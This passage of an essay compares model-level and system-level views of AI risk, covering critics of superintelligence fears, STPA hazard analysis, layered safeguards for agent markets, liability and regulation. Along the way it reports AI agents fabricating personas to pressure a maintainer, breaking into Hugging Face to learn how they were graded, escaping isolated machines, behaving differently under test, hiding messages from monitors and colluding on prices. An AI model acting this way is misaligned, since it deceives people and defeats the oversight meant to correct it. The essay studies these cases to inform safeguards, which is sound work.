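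A model with such a plan would not have to build everything it needed. It could earn money in a market, hire a laboratory, or have a lawyer threaten someone who got in its way. In AISI's test, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a software project. A diagram of that system would include the project, its rules, the false accounts and the maintainer, which all help to explain what happened. But the agent came up with the plan and used the project's openness to strangers as a way in.

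Some people hope that a society of AIs would need property rights and courts, and that these would protect humans too. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that human laws never protected the dodo, and that people often ignored the property rights of other human cultures until quite recently. The comparison with dodos omits that people would write the first laws for AI agents, while dodos had no influence over ours. That initial advantage would last only as long as the AIs accepted those laws or could not get round them.

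A group of safe members could also produce a single dangerous model. In the comments on *The IABIED statement is not literally true* (2026), where IABIED stands for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reader considers whether a billion very clever humans running at a hundred times normal speed would bring about a safe superintelligence. The reader worries that they might instead rush to build a superintelligence directly and bring disaster in months rather than years.

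Many researchers who take these dangers seriously expect something less sudden. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, notes that even *AI 2027* forecasts several competing AIs growing more capable and more power-seeking over a period of years, which would give people many chances to catch them misbehaving. Lawfare's review says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed, and what happens before the first superhuman AI. The system-level view can contribute most to the last question, because the answer depends on who is watching and whether they can act.

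### A library, a market or an agent?

Other writers think the picture of a single powerful AI is itself wrong. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that debating large models as if they were intelligent agents is "fundamentally misconceived". James Evans, one of the four co-authors, also wrote about the Sumerian scribe.

Some researchers compare a large model to a library, a market or a bureaucracy. A price sums up a lot of information about who makes and wants a product, so buyers and sellers can respond without knowing the details. A language model similarly sums up a vast amount of human writing, and can also rearrange it. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

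Farrell and colleagues do not conclude that AI is harmless. They note that summaries leave things out, as when central banks before 2008 relied on a few key figures while trouble built up in the housing market, and that cheaper printing helped to bring about the French Revolution. They also accept that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities of an intelligent agent, but say that existing systems are very far from having them and that enlarging language models will not close the gap.

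The account explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it is a poor guide to what an AI agent will do. Unlike a library catalogue, AI agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how their answers would be marked. Farrell and his co-authors could reply that these agents were models plus scaffolds, instructions and a message board, and that a model alone only generates text. That is true, but OpenAI traced the agents' persistence and habit of cheating partly to training. A program that began as a summary of human writing can meet List's conditions for agency once someone has trained it to complete long tasks and given it tools.

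In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi repeat that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They accept that institutions such as markets and bureaucracies can solve problems far beyond any individual's ability, but say that these, too, lack goals or anything else that deserves to be called intentionality. List would disagree about at least some institutions.

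### Normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor go further into policy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, and mostly as slowly. They also expect its capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. But they doubt that capability leads automatically to power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment.

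In their view, people decide how much power a system gets, and normally give it important work only after it has done well at less important work. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They think markets often reward this caution. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit.

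They also argue that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. That comparison assumes that people can trust the AI helping them. If the purchasing office's drafting model were diverting money, the clerk could hardly rely on it to find the theft. The clerk would need another model that was capable enough to catch the first and wouldn't help conceal the theft. If one model is far more capable than the rest, or all the available models are copies of one another, there may be no such model.

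Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But they discount tests in which an AI talked people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity without being persuaded. Even a large lead over human fundraisers would therefore not refute the prediction, though it could be a serious advantage to an AI trying to get money or help.

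The Hugging Face attack is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. Most of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, so no customer had been gradually giving it more responsibility. A filter at the point of adoption cannot stop a model from causing harm inside the laboratory during testing. Their advice about limited permissions and monitoring would still have applied, though, and following it might well have prevented the attack.

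They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help. But a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested is a direct challenge to their argument, since gradual adoption protects people only if a model's behaviour in small jobs is a good guide to its behaviour in large ones. That depends on the model as well as on how the organisation tests it.

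### A danger that may never exist

These disagreements matter most when somebody proposes a law. MIRI believes that human extinction is the default outcome if governments do not halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances in capability while leaving people free to use current, safe AI. Evans and colleagues complain that picturing a single vast intelligence leads to policies "aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist".

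That complaint is incomplete. A town may reasonably build a wall against a flood that never comes, so anyone who objects to the wall has to show that a flood is very unlikely, that the wall costs too much or that it would not hold. Evans and his co-authors give reasons to expect intelligence to grow through networks. But a network could contain one member much more dangerous than the others, and they don't show that this is unlikely.

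Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. Astronomers could take those measurements while the asteroid was still far away. But some of the most informative evidence about a very capable model may be available only after somebody has trained it, and MIRI wants to prevent that training.

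They also argue that limits on who may build or release powerful models, which they call nonproliferation, would cause their own harm by concentrating the technology in a few companies and governments. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening what an attacker would target, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people to report software flaws.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but thought its risks were abnormal because new abilities can surprise even the developers. He thought this could justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They conceded that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to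 adopt a technology, so their argument about slow effects on jobs is no reason to worry less about misuse. They argued against limits on the grounds that these would gain little time, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones and AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need.

This is a good argument against relying on one company or country to hold back its models, since others would soon catch up. It is weaker against a treaty like the one MIRI's researchers propose, because if everyone stopped, no one would have a more advanced model for others to catch up with. Such a treaty would be far harder to agree on and enforce. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

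They judge how extraordinary a measure is partly by whether it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A law that limits a developer because criminals might misuse its model does restrict such people. But in a case like the Hugging Face attack, the developer is directly responsible, because it trained the model, ran the test and set the permissions. By their own criterion, limits on how a company trains and tests models that might act this way would be much less extraordinary.

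The critics' fear of delay therefore has some basis. A review in Jotwell, a journal that discusses legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against laws like the California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, but not against laws on deepfakes or lost jobs. However, the reasons they give for opposing bills like California's concern costs and enforcement, and someone could study whole systems, reject those reasons and support limits on training.

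### What the two views still compete for

Researchers who expect patchwork AGI treat looking at the whole system as an addition to looking at each model. Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards for groups "in conjunction with safeguarding each individual agent", and they say every agent must be aligned before it joins a market with others.

Tomašev and his co-authors suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could control visible exchanges between agents instead of interpreting the opaque internal workings of one system. That advantage shrinks as one agent becomes more capable. In the invented office, a strong model that can handle 60 orders alone has little need to exchange anything with the others.

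Testing single models and testing groups of models draw on the same limited budget. Suppose an institute can pay for 1,000 test runs and needs 100 on each model or group for a reliable result. It can test ten models separately, but those ten form 45 pairs, so testing every pair would take 4,500 runs, and testing larger groups would take many more. If one model is far ahead of the rest, testing it thoroughly is a sensible priority. If the ten are about equally capable and will work together, some of the money should go to testing them in groups.

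Both sides also accuse each other of wasting attention. Farrell and colleagues say that stories about superintelligent agents distract people from who gains and who loses from AI now, while MIRI thinks most other concerns will be irrelevant if everyone is dead. Which subject is the distraction depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone, so arguing about attention cannot settle the disagreement. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them.

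The two views are hardest to combine in law. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people with very different views support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, although in May 2026 they still saw no concrete federal action on these in the United States. Disagreement between the two views can't explain that inaction. But the views do conflict over the release of powerful models. People who fear concentrated power, and want many defenders to have good tools, have reason to let developers publish them. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so those who fear what a single model could do have reason to keep it in a few secure places.

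## How do threat models and safeguards change when the system is the unit of analysis?

Arguments about whether to release a powerful model usually concern what that model could do by itself. An analyst who starts from the whole system looks for different warning signs and often recommends different safeguards. The table compares the two approaches for a company that uses AI agents.

| | Model-level threat model | System-level threat model |
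|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A model with dangerous abilities or aims, or a person who misuses it | An interaction between models, people, tools and rules, possibly with no faulty part |
| What analysts measure | What the model can do, and how often it misbehaves in tests | Whether controls still work, including delays, exceptions and reviewers' workload |
| Warning signs | A jump in ability, deception, or different behaviour under test | Growing backlogs, rules that nobody updates, errors that spread between agents |
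| Point of intervention | Training, refusals, access to the model | Permissions, connections, incentives, staffing, authority to stop work |
| Who answers for it | Mainly the developer | The organisation using the agents, its suppliers, a platform or a regulator, and sometimes nobody |

In *The AI Two-Step*, Chris Ansell of the Center for Catastrophic Risk Management recommends looking first at how the technology fails and then at the organisation around it. He cites Carl Macrae's study of the fatal Uber crash, which found faults in the car but also weak supervision, too little safety expertise and no formal system for managing safety.

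### Accidents without a broken part

Traditional safety engineers look for parts that could break and add spares or barriers. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks this misses many modern accidents, in which every part works as its designers intended but the parts interact badly. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of a reactor that exploded in 2014 at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands.

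Operators were warming the reactor with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Scientists had once shown that it did not react with the plant's catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests. The liquid and the catalyst reacted and produced gas. A protection system then closed an outlet, as its designers intended, to keep liquid out of the exhaust system. This trapped the gas as well, and the pressure burst the reactor.

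Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and machines have to keep a system within safe limits. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, which Leveson and Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018):

1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss if outside conditions were bad enough.
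2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each instruction could create a hazard. It might be missing, wrong in the circumstances, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. Look for causes, such as a missing report or a controller's mistaken belief about the state of the system.

### Analysing the purchasing office

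For the purchasing office, one loss would be paying too much. The hazard that could lead to it is a commitment to prices far above those of other suppliers. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around whatever the designers can partly control. This puts the office's choice of supplier inside the boundary and the supplier's prices outside it, among the conditions the office has to withstand.

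Suppose a finance manager set the 4 per cent rule. The checking model applies the rule, the clerk approves the drafts that pass, and the payment system pays. The checker receives the last price paid, but neither the clerk nor the manager receives any price history. The clerk's approval could be unsafe in each of the ways STPA lists.

| Approval is | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The clerk leaves an urgent order unapproved, and stock runs out |
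| Wrong in the circumstances | The clerk approves an order at twice the price that other suppliers charge |
| Badly timed | The clerk approves an order before the records show an earlier delivery, so the company buys the goods twice |
| In force too long | A standing approval for monthly orders continues after the price has risen |

An analyst would then ask why a competent clerk might approve the overpriced order. If 300 drafts arrive in an eight-hour day, the clerk has 96 seconds for each. The clerk may also assume that the checker compares prices with the market, while the manager assumes that the clerk does. A better drafting model would remove neither cause, but the company could send the clerk fewer drafts, print a price history on each one, or make a named person responsible for comparing suppliers.

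Delay can also make a sound decision useless. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA to its generic AI company and considers a shutdown command that arrives after an agent has done the damage. The alert might have waited in a queue, or the company's decision procedure might have taken too long. The paper also questions whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep up with fast agents. In that time, about 19 purchase orders would pass through the purchasing office.

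### What each kind of analysis misses

The 60 per cent price increase is a hazard that testing the models alone would miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes another, in a company whose agents write software. The agents' code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard against which reviewers and other agents judge new work, so a bias in the model can enter the tests that should expose it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) points out that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

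Other hazards require testing the model. Suppose the drafting model sometimes changes a supplier's bank account number, but only when a temporary worker is approving orders. STPA covers deliberate harm as well as accidents, so an analyst could list a false account number as a possible cause of loss. But a diagram of the office can't show whether this model would insert one, and the payment records will show no wrong numbers until the usual clerk goes on holiday. A tester might find the problem before then by giving the model thousands of simulated orders, with and without the usual clerk.

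*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges a related limitation in one of its other methods, which examines how ordinary changes at work can add up, as when reviewers get busier while managers grant more exceptions. The method assumes that everyone is trying to do the job, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to avoid monitoring.

There is little evidence on how well hazard analysis works for AI. The paper relied on public documents and did not confirm any of its hazards inside a real company. It also says that different analysts would probably produce different lists. For other industries, the *STPA Handbook* reports that the method found every scenario that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. But Leveson writes that very few comparisons with HAZOP, the usual method in the chemical industry, have been scientific.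 In the comparison she considers most useful, an experienced HAZOP team at a fertiliser plant recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A long list of hazards is therefore weak evidence that an analysis is complete, whichever method produced it.

### Four layers of defence

Some proposed safeguards apply to whole populations of agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe four layers of protection for markets where AI agents trade with one another.

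The first layer is the design of the market. Agents would work in a closed environment and reach the outside world only through monitored gateways. Each would have an identity tied to a legal owner and put down a deposit before taking on risky work. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if activity rose suddenly, and small charges would discourage agents from flooding one another with messages. At a tenth of a cent per request, the agents that flooded the queue in Anthropic's experiment would have paid about $20 for each accepted job.

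The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable way for people to shut down the agent and any work it has delegated. The third is monitoring by people and programs. Tomašev and his co-authors want some alarm thresholds to be secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. The fourth layer is regulation from outside the market, including liability, insurance and limits on how much power one group of agents can accumulate.

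The layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons, as the paper recognises. If each of the four independently misses one attack in ten, one in 10,000 will get past all four. If they all rely on the same AI model and it misses the same attacks in every layer, one in ten could get through.

A market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, but every gateway that lets them do so is also a possible way out. People could approve the most important actions, but a busy market could easily overwhelm them. OpenAI's test agents reached the internet from computers that were supposed to be isolated, so it would be unwise to assume that a market will stay isolated.

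Safeguards can also work against each other. Tomašev and colleagues want a tamper-proof record of every agent's actions, so that investigators can trace harm to its source. But in Anthropic's pricing experiment, selling agents matched one another's prices by reading a public list. If such agents could also read the tamper-proof record, it might help them collude.

Many of the measures still need to be developed, according to the paper itself, and nobody has tested the four layers together. Bakker's coding experiment offers some indirect support for dividing a market into compartments, because cheating rarely spread when each agent could see only a few others.

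### Making rule-breaking unprofitable

Pierucci and colleagues build on this proposal with "institutional AI". They want to design agents' roles, incentives and supervision so that following the rules is each agent's best option, whatever its training has disposed it to do. They accept that training still matters, but doubt that it can guarantee good behaviour once an agent can gain from breaking the rules.

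Their central device is a governance graph, a public diagram showing the statuses an agent can have, such as fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. A separate machine-readable document states the rules. One program checks the agents' records for violations, and another imposes the penalties.

If u(a) is what an agent gains from action a, and S(a) is the penalty for it, the agent's new payoff is

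u(a) − S(a)

No agent benefits from breaking the rules on its own if a monitor catches every violation and the penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain. For a violation that earns $100, a fine of $101 is then enough. If the monitor catches only 5 per cent of violations, the fine has to exceed $2,000 to make the violation unprofitable on average.

The argument is weaker against collusion, one of the main problems it is meant to solve, because agents gain from collusion only by acting together. Suppose a seller gains nothing by raising its price alone, because it loses its customers, but each seller gains $500 if they all raise their prices. A penalty based on what one seller could gain alone would be far too small. The monitor might also miss the agreement. Pierucci and his co-authors themselves cite evidence that models can hide messages in innocent-looking text.

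Penalties also have to matter to the agents. An agent trained to maximise profit may respond to a fine, but one that stops existing when its task ends may have no reason to care about a suspension. The January 2026 paper is theoretical, and its companion paper applies the idea to simulated markets. The theoretical paper's formula is most useful for working out what a regulator would need to know, including the gains from cheating and the chance of detection.

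### Where one company's control ends

In August 2026, Australia's industry department published advice it had commissioned from the Gradient Institute, without committing the government to any policy. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) classifies groups of agents by who governs them. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may agree on common rules, or agents may interact on the open internet with no shared authority.

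At first, one company controls the purchasing office. If a supplier then starts using an AI agent to answer the office's messages, the office is dealing with an agent that the company cannot inspect, retrain or switch off, even though nothing inside the office has changed. The company could refuse to deal with such agents, agree on rules with the supplier, or treat every message as untrustworthy.

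Within one organisation, many controls are straightforward. Agents can pass work to each other on forms with fixed fields, so that a missing fact leaves a visible blank. They can check at every step that a request is authorised, instead of trusting it because another agent sent it. Managers can insert known errors to test the people who review the work. If a purchasing clerk stopped only five of 20 planted overpriced orders, the company would learn that human approval was catching about a quarter of such orders.

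Reid and colleagues illustrate the need for such controls with AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

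A record of who created the file, and on what evidence, would probably have helped. Reid and colleagues also recommend using different models to avoid shared mistakes, but the Village already had a mixture of models and the error spread anyway. They offer their controls as options for organisations to choose from, and don't claim that any is a complete solution.

Testing whole systems is also difficult. Agents and the connections between them may change after a company starts using them, so it can be hard to say which version of the system to test. Each added agent multiplies the number of possible situations. Ten agents that can each be in any of five states have 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost ten million. The agents may also respond differently each time, so testers have to repeat each trial. In practice they use simplified simulations, which may leave out the conditions that later cause a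 failure.

Some safeguards depend on cooperation between developers. Supervisors can learn a lot from an agent's written reasoning as long as it is in language people understand. Training agents for speed and efficiency could gradually make their reasoning unreadable. One developer could avoid such training, but its agents might still have to work with agents from developers that did not.

### When nobody is to blame

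When harm results from the actions of many people or agents, there may be nobody who deserves the blame. List calls this a responsibility gap in his interview with Franklin and Rachman. Corporate law can already fill such gaps. A court can order a corporation to pay compensation even if no manager or employee is personally liable, and some countries also hold corporations criminally liable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for groups of AI agents.

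List says that not everything about corporations carries over to AI. A court can take a corporation's money, but it is unclear what it could take from an AI system. Deposits and compulsory insurance are partial answers. If an agent deposits $1,000 and causes $50,000 of damage, the deposit covers only 2 per cent, so someone else has to be liable for the rest.

Treating the AI system as the responsible party could leave victims largely uncompensated. Suppose a company moves its agents into a separate legal entity that owns $10,000, and they cause $1 million of harm. If the victims can claim only against that entity, they will recover at most 1 per cent of their losses. This is a practical concern because Argentina's government has been considering legal status for AI-run corporations. A court can instead hold the owner liable without deciding whether the agents together have goals of their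 own.

Reid and colleagues observe that investigators may lack part of the record, or have all of it and still struggle to identify the decisive step. Better records can close some gaps, but when the harm came from many individually reasonable actions, there is no decisive step to find. Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which role or owner will be accountable.

Whoever has to answer for a harm also needs the power to prevent it. Leveson includes responsibility, authority and accountability in her control loops for this reason. If the purchasing clerk has to answer for overpayments but cannot see past prices or change the 4 per cent rule, the company has someone to blame but is no less likely to overpay again.

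### What current rules apply to

Many rules for advanced AI start from a single model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations. Ten models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ calculations each would all fall below that threshold, however capable they were together. The European Commission can designate a model on other grounds, but each designation still applies to one model. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply to AI systems according to their purpose. These rules come closer to the system-level view, but two systems that each comply could still create a danger when they interact.

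California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The EU has a code of practice with similar aims. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, neither defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight.

That paper also combined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about their safety frameworks with other public documents to describe a typical company. The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access to computers, but much vaguer about who was in charge. They did not say who could pause or restrict a model, or who kept the access rules up to date. They named someone who could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. The companies may have such people, but outsiders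 cannot check.

Developers report their tests of each new model in a document called a system card. Tests of one model's abilities and tendencies would not reveal these gaps, because the gaps are in the company's organisation. They also would not reliably reveal dangers that arise when several models interact. A company's framework could cover those dangers if the company tested its agents in groups, but dangers from interactions between two companies' agents could fall outside both frameworks.

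Regulators could ask for figures that show whether controls still work, such as the time between an alert and a response, the amount of AI-written code per human reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to security rules. Current regulation does not generally require such figures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recommends publishing summaries and giving the full figures to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker. An auditor who saw only one company's figures might still miss a supplier whose agent was raising prices for fifty customers at once, keeping each increase just under the limit set by that customer's checker, because detecting the pattern would require comparing the customers' records.
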